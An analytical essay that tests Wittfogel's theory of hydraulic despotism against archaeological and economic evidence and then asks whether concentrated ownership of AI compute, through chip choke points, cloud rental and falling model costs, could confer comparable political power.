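# Wittfogel's hydraulic despotism as an analogy for centralized control of compute

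## Did large waterworks produce despotic states?

In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the German-American historian Karl Wittfogel argued that governments that built and ran large waterworks gained absolute power over the farmers who depended on them. He called a society whose farming relied on such works a hydraulic society. His theory combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that waterworks created the first states, that large irrigation systems need a central manager, and that irrigated societies became more autocratic than those that relied on rain.

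### The first states

Southern Mesopotamia, now southern Iraq, should be the theory's best case. Farmers there cannot grow crops without river water, and some of the first states in history arose there. The archaeologist Robert McCormick Adams spent decades surveying the plain, aiming to record every ancient settlement and watercourse in the areas he covered. He found early communities along natural river branches, where people could water their fields through short ditches. The large artificial canals came later, when kings already ruled. At a Chicago symposium in 1958, Adams concluded that nothing linked the rise of dynastic authority in the south to the administrative needs of a major canal system.

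The anthropologist Robert Carneiro widened this into a general objection in *Science* in 1970. He pointed out that the first states in Mexico belong to the Formative period, while large irrigation systems there do not seem to be older than the Classic period that followed. For China he relied on the historian Jacques Gernet, who thought that existing states, and the trained labor their armies supplied, had made the great irrigation projects possible. Carneiro conceded that where large irrigation systems did exist, they "unquestionably" added to the power and scope of the state. He disputed only the claim that they had created it, and a reader who cares mainly about despotism can give up that claim without much loss.

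Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, revisited the question with a natural experiment. The rivers of southern Iraq run on raised beds between natural levees. When a surge from upstream broke a levee, the river below the break shifted within weeks to a new course, typically 30 to 40 kilometers away, while the stretch above it stayed in place. One such shift happened around 2850 BCE. The economists divided the plain into five-kilometer squares and compared those that lost their river with those whose access to water had not changed, before and after the shift, between 3900 and 2700 BCE.

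The comparison distinguishes between two views of why governments form. If an elite sets up a state to extract wealth, states should appear beside the rivers, where there are harvests to take. If communities set up a state to solve a shared problem, states should appear in places the river has moved away from, because bringing the water back takes long canals that cross several communities' land.

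States were more likely to form where the river had shifted away. Losing the river raised the probability that a square belonged to a state by 14 percentage points, at a time when about 24 percent of squares belonged to one. The whole effect came from new states such as Nippur, Adab and Umma, not from the expansion of older ones. Squares that lost the river also became 12 percentage points more likely to have canals. The pattern was strongest where settlements lay one below another on the slope of the plain, so that a single canal could serve several of them. Where each settlement would have needed its own canal, losing the river had no effect.

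Allen and colleagues read this as evidence for a social contract, in which people paid tribute in return for coordination. The results are consistent with that reading but do not establish it. The evidence of tribute is the survival of clay tablets in the nearest city, and a tablet that records a delivery of grain does not show how willingly anyone gave it. The test also assumes that an extractive ruler would gain little from land without a river. That assumption fails once a canal is dug, because the land becomes productive again and whoever controls the canal can cut off its water, which is the situation Wittfogel described. The sample also provides less evidence than its 932 squares suggest, because only five new states formed within the area.

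The study does not overturn Adams either. Five cities already had administrative buildings before the river moved, and Uruk had them by about 3900 BCE, a thousand years earlier. The study's map of the plain just before the shift shows no canals in the south, where Uruk lay. A need for canals may explain a second wave of states, but it cannot explain the earlier state at Uruk.

Recent work on the ancient coastline suggests how cities could have grown without big canals. Giosan (2025) proposes that the first high-yield farming in Sumer, the southernmost part of the plain, used Persian Gulf tides to water the fields, and that this gave rise to cities. As the delta grew and cut communities off from the sea, they came to rely on the unpredictable rivers and later built the extensive canal networks of the Early Dynastic city-states. This account is reconstructed from the changing shape of the coast,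 and the tidal mechanism is so far a plausible proposal. It fits Adams's chronology and the river-shift results, which also suggest that cities came before the canals and that people built canals when easier sources of water failed.

### Who ran the canals

Hunt and Hunt (1976), in *Canal irrigation and local social organization*, sort theories of irrigation and politics by whether they stress the surplus irrigation yields or the labor it demands. Nearly all the debate until then had concerned labor, and Wittfogel was its most prominent theorist. His argument depends on the claim that large waterworks require central command.

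The early Mesopotamian states do not support this claim. Cutting and maintaining canals was a royal duty, but according to Allen and colleagues the ruler only coordinated the work, and lineages, large kinship groups that traced themselves to a common ancestor, did it. The *lugal*, the head of the ruling lineage, had no enforceable authority over individuals. He dealt with the heads of other lineages, who supplied the labor and passed on the tribute. On one canal near the city of Lagash, a temple, several professional groups and some private individuals shared the upkeep because they all benefited from it. The title *lugal* first appears in the tablets after the river shift, but mentions of lesser chiefs also rise, by about 40 percent, so the new rulers seem to have worked through local leaders instead of replacing them. This arrangement changed from about 2000 BCE, as assemblies faded and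 slavery became more central.

Rice farmers in Bali have handled the daily allocation of water without the bureaucracy that Wittfogel thought this task created. They belong to *subaks*, associations whose members draw water from a common source. In *Priests and Programmers* (1991), the anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing described how the subaks along a river agree on planting dates through a network of water temples. If everyone floods the fields in the same week, farmers downstream run short of water, but if neighbors plant at different times, rats and insects move from one ripening field to the next. The only remedy for the pests is to leave a wide block of fields fallow at the same time. Upstream farmers have a selfish reason to share water, because if they took all they wanted, pests from their downstream neighbors' fields would reach them. In the 1970s the government urged farmers to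 plant new rice varieties as often as they could. The common timetable broke down, pests multiplied, and farmers returned to the temple schedules in the following decade. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer later simulated 172 subaks on two rivers and got the best harvests when groups coordinated on roughly the scale of the real temples. Some historians think Lansing understates the part that Balinese kings played in the larger waterworks.

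The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users of a shared resource, including irrigation systems in several of her cases, can often write and enforce their own rules for it. Wingender (2014), in *Agriculture and Development*, accepts that such systems exist but considers them unstable, since they depend on continual bargaining and are attractive for elites to seize where property rights are weak. The claim of instability is hard to reconcile with Ostrom's own examples, such as the irrigated lands around Valencia, where farmers have governed their canals for centuries. The risk of seizure is a better objection, but it concerns power more than management, since a lord's takeover of a working canal is not evidence that the canal needed a lord to run it.

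Some rulers did manage water much as Wittfogel imagined. In Hunza, in what is now northern Pakistan, Mir Silim Khan came to power in 1790, ordered massive irrigation works and united three small states whose earlier rulers had held mostly nominal power. Wingender recounts that villagers then had to follow a timetable for planting, irrigating and harvesting, or pay fines. Here, too, the ruler came before the canals, but the canals made him much stronger, as Carneiro had allowed. A wide range of arrangements lies between Hunza's and Bali's. James Boyce's *Technological and Institutional Alternatives in Asian Rice Irrigation* finds that rice irrigation in Asia often requires action beyond the single farm, and that societies differ considerably in how well they handle it. Boyce traces the differences to population pressure, geography, landholding and culture as well as to the state. Large waterworks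 require coordination, which several kinds of institution can provide.

### China and "total power"

Wittfogel specialized in China, but other specialists on China sharply criticized *Oriental Despotism*, his study of "total power". Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, denied that the imperial government had the absolute power Wittfogel attributed to it and pointed to the long record of peasant rebellions. He also thought that Wittfogel had ignored how much modern Western societies depend on bureaucracy. Frederick Mote, a historian of the Ming dynasty, accepted that China had known despotism but argued in 1961 that it had grown over time and reached its full severity only under the Ming, who took power in 1368. Chinese states had by then been managing rivers for well over a thousand years, so river management alone cannot explain why despotism became most severe so late.

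In *Lineages of the Absolutist State* (1974), the Marxist historian Perry Anderson criticized Wittfogel's category for grouping imperial Rome, tsarist Russia, the Hopi of Arizona and Inca Peru, societies with almost nothing in common. Wittfogel had a partial answer, since he thought that despotic power often spread from an irrigated core into regions that farmed with rain. This explains why he could include a state like Russia, which had little irrigation of its own. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a despotic state without waterworks can always be classified as the periphery of a hydraulic one.

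Even at the irrigated core, regimes varied in how absolute they were. *The Origins of Political Institutions and Property Rights* (Benati, Guerriero and Zaina, 2022) follows 44 Mesopotamian polities at half-century intervals from 3050 to 1750 BCE. In periods with cooler growing seasons, rulers shared more of their decision-making power and farmers held stronger rights to use land. The paper attributes this to elites needing other people's cooperation in hard times and having to offer something in return.

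### Irrigated land and autocracy today

None of this rules out an average tendency for irrigation to produce autocracy. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, looked for one across countries. They had good reasons not to simply compare countries by how much land they irrigate. Strong autocracies may be better at building canals, so the causation could run backwards. Rich countries may be both more democratic and better able to pay for irrigation, which would hide a real effect. Systematic figures also begin only in 1961, and during the twentieth century cheap drilling and pumping spread irrigation to many farms where it adds little to the harvest.

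So they measured how much a country stood to gain from irrigation. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has estimated, for small cells of land across the globe, how far irrigation would raise yields above what rain alone allows, given the soil, temperature, sunlight and nearby water. From these estimates the economists calculated

irrigation potential = (arable land where irrigation more than doubles yields) ÷ (all arable land)

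The result is 1 for Egypt, 0 for Denmark and 0.42 for Argentina. No ruler could have altered it, which rules out reverse causation. But it is only a rough guide to actual irrigation in the past, with a correlation of 0.31 across 312 premodern societies with intensive farming.

They measure regimes by the polity2 index, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic countries to +10 for the most democratic, averaged over 1991 to 2010. In the version of the study in Wingender's thesis, countries with full irrigation potential score 9.7 points lower than countries with none. Among countries on the same continent, the gap shrinks to 5.8 points, close to the six points in the published article. That is a large difference, more than the five points that separated Turkey from Algeria in 2010.

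The estimate depends on the choice of controls. Controlling for oil production leaves it at about five points. Controlling for the Muslim share of the population cuts it to 3.7, at the edge of statistical significance, though many Muslim countries are dry and depend on irrigation, so the two influences are hard to separate. The gap is about 11 points among countries that Europeans never colonized and about 3.4 among former colonies, which suggests that colonial rule overlaid older institutions. Wingender told ScienceNordic that North Africa is less democratic than Europe "largely due to" its past agriculture. That claim goes further than the main estimate, which compares countries within continents and can be applied to differences between Africa and Europe only by extrapolation.

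The economists could not compare regimes within countries, since one national government covers every region, so they compared opinions instead, using survey responses from about 96,000 people in 747 regions of 70 countries. People in regions with full irrigation potential rated democracy about 0.07 points lower on a four-point scale than people elsewhere in the same country. This matches the direction of the national result, but the effect is very small and concerns attitudes rather than institutions.

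Data on premodern societies show more directly who held power. In their 2012 draft, the same economists examined 770 farming societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of anthropologists' observations, and identified 40 where an elite owed its position to controlling scarce resources, chiefly land. Full irrigation potential raised the probability of such an elite by 17 percentage points in the simplest comparison, and by about 12 points with every geographic control included.

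In all these results, the effect of irrigation may be mixed with the effect of people having nowhere to flee. A place with high irrigation potential is dry land beside a dependable source of water, and Carneiro's own theory of the state was that coercion works where barren country surrounds fertile land and people cannot escape. Egypt is an extreme case of that as well. The regressions control for rainfall, temperature and soil, but not for the difficulty of escape, which may account for part of the six points.

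### Landlords or tax collectors

Bentzen and colleagues attribute the gap to who came to own the water. Irrigation allowed landed elites in dry regions to monopolize both water and fertile land, which later gave them the means and the motive to resist democracy. The monopoly was easy to hold because an owner needed to guard only the stretch of canal nearest the source, and few small farmers could afford to challenge it by building their own system. A geographer who visited Persia in the 1920s described wealthy families buying desert, paying for waterworks and drawing in hundreds of tenants, whom the need for water "easily reduced to virtual slavery". In Punjab in the 1920s, districts with more canal irrigation also had more land under tenants, with a correlation of 0.58. Bentzen and colleagues add in the published article that dependence on irrigation predicts unequal landholding, both between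 countries and among premodern societies.

This account keeps Wittfogel's central idea, that people who cannot do without a controllable resource are in the power of whoever controls it. But it drops the managerial state and makes the aristocracy the oppressor that holds democracy back, whereas Wittfogel believed that hydraulic rulers tolerated no independent aristocracy. On the north coast of Peru, from about 900 to 1532, local lords gave farmers water in return for labor and owed tribute to greater lords above them. The hierarchy outlasted three successive ruling civilizations, and the state at the top drew a good income from it without directing the water in detail.

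The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Zvika Neeman emphasize how irrigation helped rulers and landlords estimate what farmers produced. Rain falls unevenly, so a landlord or tax collector who receives little grain from a rain-fed farm cannot tell whether the weather was bad or the farmer hid some of the crop. On irrigated land, he can see how much water a plot received and work out what it should have produced. Egyptian officials could estimate the crop from the height of the Nile flood and set taxes before the harvest. On this view, irrigation raised appropriability, the ease with which a ruler or owner can measure and seize what others produce. A ruler who can tax easily has less need to bargain with his subjects, and so less reason to offer them representation.

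The appropriability account keeps Wittfogel's powerful central ruler, but that ruler no longer has to build, run or even control the canals. This removes a standard objection to Wittfogel, that local people managed the water in Egypt. A pharaoh who could predict the harvest could leave the canals to the villages and punish any landlord who delivered too little. In later work with Luigi Pascali, Mayshar and Moav extend the point beyond irrigation, arguing that early states arose where crops were easy to store, and therefore to tax, more than where land was productive.

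The two explanations are compatible, and Bentzen and colleagues use the predictability of irrigated harvests to explain why absentee landlords did so well. They concede that their method cannot separate the possible channels. In Mesopotamia, a small elite held most of the land in the irrigated south, while independent farmers were common in the rain-fed north. One would expect this pattern whether the elite's advantage came from owning the water or from knowing the yield.

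Neither mechanism means that irrigation always leads to autocracy. Wingender compares irrigation with oil, noting that Norway stayed democratic after finding oil because it already had firm democratic institutions and a varied economy. Few ancient societies had comparable checks on their rulers when they dug their first canals. Western democracies greatly expanded their irrigation in the twentieth century, and he thinks it unlikely that this weakened their institutions.

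## Does compute have the qualities that made water a means of control?

AI developers depend on compute, the processing capacity in chips and data centers, to train and run their models. A few companies own most of it, and many writers worry about the power this could give those companies. Hardly any have compared it with the power that Wittfogel attributed to the rulers of hydraulic societies. Searches of the web and preprint archives turn up one explicit comparison and one essay that comes close to making one.

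### Who has drawn the comparison

*Digital Feudalism or Digital Despotism*, an abstract for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, makes the comparison explicitly. It questions feudalism as a model for an economy built on surveillance and generative AI, and suggests "digital despotism" instead, "somewhat parallel to 'hydraulic societies' beyond Europe". The reasoning is geopolitical: national computing networks grouped around the United States and China are replacing the crumbling open internet of the 1990s. The abstract does not discuss which qualities compute shares with water, and it ends with the question of what such a comparison might uncover.

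Keller Scholl's *Water Above the Ocean* comes close to the comparison, though it mentions neither Wittfogel nor compute. It replies to an essay which argued that technology determines how societies turn out and that a highly automated future will be very good by default. Scholl agrees that the way a society produces its goods goes far to predict its character, and gives rice as the first example. Rice needs irrigation that a large group pays for and controls, and neighbors have to agree on when to drain their fields, whereas wheat suits family farms. Scholl applies the same reasoning to AI, and worries that if governments no longer depended on their citizens for valuable labor, people would have to trust in the kindness of rulers or in the power of a population that produces nothing the rulers need.

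The evidence on rice is about people's attitudes, a narrower subject than government. One of the studies behind *Water Above the Ocean* tested individualism by having people draw circles for themselves and their friends, and loyalty by asking them to imagine a friend who lied in a business deal. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected to this study. The water temples of Bali also show that rice farmers can coordinate without a despot.

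Feudalism and oil are more familiar comparisons. Under feudalism, many lords held their own land and followers, so the comparison suits a world in which several technology companies each collect rent from their own users. ZNetwork's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* describes how the state helped large postwar companies earn monopoly rents through defense contracts, favorable regulation and intellectual property law. The oil comparison rests on the resource curse, the tendency of countries that discover oil to end up worse off, partly because rulers who live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). As *Compute Curse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes their argument, powerful actors who control advanced AI will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. Hydraulic despotism,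 the absolute rule that Wittfogel attributed to hydraulic societies, differs from feudalism in having a single center. It differs from rule funded by oil because the ruler needs his subjects to pay taxes and perform the corvée, the unpaid labor that keeps the canals open. So although Scholl's argument starts from rice, its concern with rulers who can do without their citizens has more in common with oil than with irrigation.

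### Finding and measuring compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate AI through compute because it is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these features, since people can easily copy and share them. Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium, and they write for policymakers who want AI to be safe. But the features that help a regulator would also help a despot, and the paper lists the concentration of power among the risks of its approach.

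A large data center is almost as hard to hide as a canal. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and frontier projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of them. By late 2025 the world's AI data centers had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, an independent research group. Epoch AI can estimate the capacity of facilities from the outside, even in China. It estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

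Individual chips are much easier to hide, and smugglers move them in bulk. Farmers could steal water from a canal, but they could not ship enough of it abroad to supply a rival kingdom. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip released in 2022, reached China illicitly through the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Some of the chips may have passed through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

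Counting compute is simple once the chips are found. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts every type of chip into a common unit:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (operations per second of the chip ÷ operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The owner of a data center can calculate this exactly, but outsiders can only estimate a company's compute use within wide margins because they cannot see how it divides its chips among its products, research and customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the compute that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

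Compute differs from water, however, because the number of chips is a poor guide to what they produce. Egyptian officials could predict a harvest from the Nile flood, but a chip's output changes from year to year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A cloud company knows how many hours of chip time a customer has used, but not what the customer earned from them. The gains from compute are therefore harder to appropriate than those from irrigation were, though the owner can still charge a high price or refuse service.

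### Withholding compute

The supply chain for AI chips has several choke points, where one party can cut off the others. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. TSMC fabricates nearly all AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that these chips use. Nvidia's chips, which it designs and TSMC fabricates, accounted for over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* gives Nvidia 88 percent of the market for graphics processors, which excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

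These companies hold their positions because a rival supply chain is very hard to build. Huawei has been trying to build one since American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Small farmers in dry regions who could not afford to dig their own canal were in a similar position.

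Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google leads, with around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of Google's holdings to chips that Google designed. The imbalance between countries is even greater. Customs records analyzed in October 2026 suggest that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

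Some of the best-known AI developers rent their compute. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both own very little of that hardware. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the industry's belief in ever bigger models keeps developers dependent on the cloud companies, which benefits those companies. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. The cloud companies therefore have plenty of other uses for their chips, which makes a threat to withhold them more credible.

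An AI developer can rent compute from more than one provider, whereas a farmer at the end of a canal usually had no second canal to draw from. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceX, which develops its own models, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Having several providers helps less when all of them are short of chips, and in 2025 demand ran well ahead of supply. Even so, the providers would resemble a single hydraulic ruler only if they acted together or a government directed them. The same is true of the choke points further up the supply chain, which different companies control in several countries. ASML could stop TSMC from expanding, but it could not tell TSMC's customers what to do with their chips.

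Control also depends on whether an owner rents out compute or sells it. A cloud company can close a customer's account at once, much as a canal official can shut a gate, but a chip keeps working after it is sold. Among leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, so a buyer who loses access to new chips falls behind gradually. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways of building remote enforcement into the hardware, which could let a seller cut off a buyer's compute even after the sale.

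American policy toward China shows that governments can withhold compute but find it hard to keep doing so. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them to Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and a rule in January 2026 allowed such exports case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips. Smuggling had already supplied a large share of what the controls were meant to deny.

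### Doing without it

Wittfogel's argument applies only to a resource that people cannot replace. The four features of compute that Sastry and colleagues list do not show whether it is irreplaceable, because a resource can be easy to locate, count and withhold and still have substitutes.

Unlike water, compute is something people can make more of. *Compute Curse* raises this as an objection to its own comparison with oil, which countries find in the ground. Since 2024, manufacturers have increased the computing power of the AI chips they sell each quarter about 2.5-fold a year, while a river delivers roughly what the rain and snow upstream allow. People can also trade chips across the world, whereas water is too heavy to carry far from its channel. But more supply does not by itself loosen control. The five largest owners increased their share of the world's compute during this boom because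 they bought most of the new chips.

A greater difference from water is that AI is rapidly getting cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

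Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. The computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two and a half years, or about 1.3-fold a year. The remaining factor of ten must come mostly from models and software that do the same work with fewer operations. This know-how can replace compute, and it spreads more easily than chips.

Suppose that a developer can spend only one thirteenth as much as a richer rival. If costs went on falling 13-fold a year, and if that rate applied to everything the developer needed, it would reach the rival's present score in about a year. For other budgets,

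delay in years = log(rival's budget ÷ own budget) ÷ log(13)

A developer with a hundredth of the rival's budget would need about 1.8 years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that prices fall more slowly, 5- to 10-fold a year, and at those rates the developer with a thirteenth of the budget would need 13 to 19 months. The rival keeps advancing in the meantime, so if neither budget changes, the poorer developer stays a year behind for good. Each time the rival triples its spending, the delay grows by about five months. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

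Crops, by contrast, went on needing about as much water as before, so farmers still depended on the canal. A farmer with a thirteenth of a neighbor's water could wait decades and still not harvest as much as the neighbor had at the start.

Falling costs free the developer less than these figures suggest. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, but someone still has to train the cheaper model and let others use it. In their example, both the older model and the cheaper one came from OpenAI. A customer whose bill falls several hundredfold can still lose access if the seller refuses to serve it. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sees the decline as a strength of the leading companies, because their models are becoming cheaper as well as better, which gives customers less reason to switch to open ones.

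Independence therefore depends more on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Larger open models came closer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between open and closed models had reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024, but it was not wide. In March 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek, known for its open-weight models, stood 79 points below the leader, Anthropic, in a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. On the ranking's chess-style scale, voters would be expected to prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 percent of the time.

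Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot take it back, and a cloud company that refuses to host it cannot stop them from running it on their own machines. They still need enough hardware, and while one graphics card may be enough to answer one person's questions, a company that wants to run thousands of AI agents at once needs a data center, which it would probably have to rent. New open-weight models also depend on someone continuing to pay for training and publish the results. If the developers of the best open models stopped publishing, users would keep the models they had but fall further behind each year.

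How much the falling cost of AI matters depends on what people need it for. A clinic that uses a model to summarize patient records has a fairly fixed need, like a household's need for grain, and falling costs make it easier to meet every year. A government that fears a rival's cyberattacks has to keep up with that rival, and last year's best model may not be enough. For such users, the trend is toward dependence. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed, with AI systems, which are growing and moving into ever larger data centers. The essay warns that the few who can afford such systems may capture all the economic value they generate.

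## Could control of compute become political power?

A company that captured most of the value of AI would be extremely rich, but Wittfogel was explaining political rule. In his account, waterworks required a manager, who needed a large number of laborers. The organization that counted and commanded those laborers could also tax them, police them and crush any noble or priest who might have resisted. Owning chips does not by itself start this process, and some of its steps apply to compute much better than others.

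### The case for a central manager

Flood control is the closest parallel to central oversight of AI. A gap in one village's levee can drown the next village's crops, and the first village could never pay for the damage. Sastry and colleagues similarly justify controlling compute in advance on the grounds that some harms from AI could be too large for anyone to compensate the victims afterwards. They sketch several forms of control. Cloud companies could report large training runs to a regulator. A developer might have to submit safety audit results before it could rent enough compute for a large deployment. Several parties could each hold a vote or a veto over risky training runs, which would resemble the system of Bali's water temples more than the rule of a pharaoh. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

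An overseer of this kind would draw its power from being able to refuse permission, without having to organize mass labor as Wittfogel's managers did. Sastry and colleagues warn that this power is dangerous because centralizing authority over compute gives greater control over a resource that is increasingly important to the economy and politics. Companies might capture the regulator and use the state for their own ends, and attackers might seize any switch that lets the regulator turn off chips remotely. The paper also cites historical cases in which centralized power suppressed dissent and led to bad economic decisions.

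It proposes five safeguards:

- Regulators should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. That would exempt nearly everything, since data-center AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.
- They should protect privacy, for example with hardware that reveals whether a computation followed the rules and nothing else.
- They should keep advance controls for harms too large to remedy later.
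- They should review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year.
- The law should limit what regulators can demand, and should provide for judicial review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public comment.

The legal safeguards work only while courts, firms, cities and other independent centers of power are strong enough to enforce them against a ruler. The hydraulic despots Wittfogel described tolerated no such bodies. In *All Watched Over*, an AI safety researcher accepts that the dangers of AI are real but notes that governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy era, to take away people's freedoms. The essay concludes that no one should have a monopoly on advanced AI, whether a government, a safety-conscious company or the AI itself.

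The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects governments to loosen their control instead. He thinks competition with China and the need for economic growth will lead them to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. He points out that President Trump, on the day he took office in January 2025, revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety, which had required developers to report the largest training runs. Carvalho predicts that the state will then finance the leading companies, limit competition among them and guard their models from theft, until state and industry are hard to tell apart. Exemptions and subsidies would then concentrate power without a central manager.

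### Refusing access

An owner who can refuse access to compute has leverage without managing anything. Carvalho describes a firm that has cut its staff and rebuilt its work around AI. It cannot easily go back, so its supplier can raise the price and take much of the profit. A supplier could also cut off people or organizations it disliked, or quietly degrade their AI agents, which would be hard to prove. Countries could be vulnerable too, since a foreign supplier could withdraw its AI systems much as a union withdraws labor in a strike.

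This argument assumes that frontier AI stays expensive and that the leading companies are few enough to act together. Carvalho concedes that cheap AI would remove most of the leverage. He thought cheap AI had become much more likely after DeepSeek released an inexpensive open-weight model in January 2025, although companies selling applications built on such models might still gain considerable political influence. In 2024, the owners of compute did not seem to be using their position for political ends, and Sastry and colleagues compared their unused leverage to social media companies' power over speech on their platforms.

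The evidence on irrigation modestly favors elite monopoly over the need for a manager as the route to political power. Shared canals could run without a despot, and elite monopoly is one of two plausible explanations for the link between irrigation and autocracy. Monopoly also leads to a different political outcome, because it benefited landlords, whose nearest modern counterpart would be an industry rich enough to shape the laws that govern it.

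Carvalho suggests that AI companies could gain political power if automation reduces wages. Governments would collect less income tax just as more people needed support, so they would have to bargain with AI companies for revenue, and the companies would gain a say in how governments spend it. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that the bipartisan American campaign against data centers distracts people from the political and financial influence of the companies behind them. Blocking a data center in one town moves the compute elsewhere without changing who owns it.

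### Rulers who need no workers

Hydraulic rulers depended on the corvée, the forced labor of their subjects. Carvalho's most alarming argument is that AI could free rulers from needing anyone's labor. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and he assumes that AI can match humans at cognitive work and that humanoid robots can do physical work.

Carvalho starts from the history of democracy. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they needed healthy, educated workers and feared riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and could halt production. If machines did all the work, elites would lose both reasons to share. They could let public schools and pensions decay, and would have little reason to pay for a universal basic income. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory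 to make robots, which grow its food and run its household. The family no longer sells anything or pays wages, so the state has no transactions to tax.

Unlike the argument about refusing access, this one does not depend on a few companies dominating the market. A thousand competing owners of robots would have as little need for workers as a single owner.

Carvalho adds that people might become less productive as AI improves. A student who sees that AI can outperform 85 percent of programmers has less reason to learn programming. If enough students give up, the same AI might outperform 95 percent of the next generation without improving. He acknowledges considerable evidence that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, medical diagnosis and software development, so this decline remains a conjecture about later systems.

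The history of irrigation complicates his main argument, because being needed did not make hydraulic subjects free. Egypt's rulers depended on their laborers and compelled them to work anyway. Dependence protects workers from compulsion only if they can withhold their labor by striking together or leaving, and people surrounded by desert could do neither easily. Being needed still gave them a more basic protection, since a ruler who let them starve lost his workforce and his taxes. Carvalho's scenario would remove even that protection, which makes it potentially worse than hydraulic despotism and closer to what Scholl fears.

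The scenario is weakest on the transition, because elites would have to dismantle democratic institutions while most people could still vote and many still had jobs. Carvalho does not think the outcome is inevitable and proposes stronger competition policy, legislators chosen partly by lot, and AI systems developed by countries outside the United States.

### The cost of watching everyone

Wittfogel thought that total control was too expensive. Administrative returns, or what rulers gained from each further effort to manage or control society, eventually fell below the cost, so rulers left villages some freedom in matters that did not threaten them. Suppose close supervision of a village would bring in ten extra silver coins a year and the official who did it would cost fifteen. The ruler would leave the village alone, but he would send the official if the cost dropped to five.

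AI could make surveillance cheaper, because software can scan faces and read messages, work a government once had to pay informers to do. Falling AI prices therefore help secret police as well as small developers.

Some of the best evidence comes from China. Carvalho cites two 2023 studies by Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems and that these purchases helped quell it. China also exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. But suppressing protests is far short of total control, and the studies predate AI agents that can work on their own for hours.

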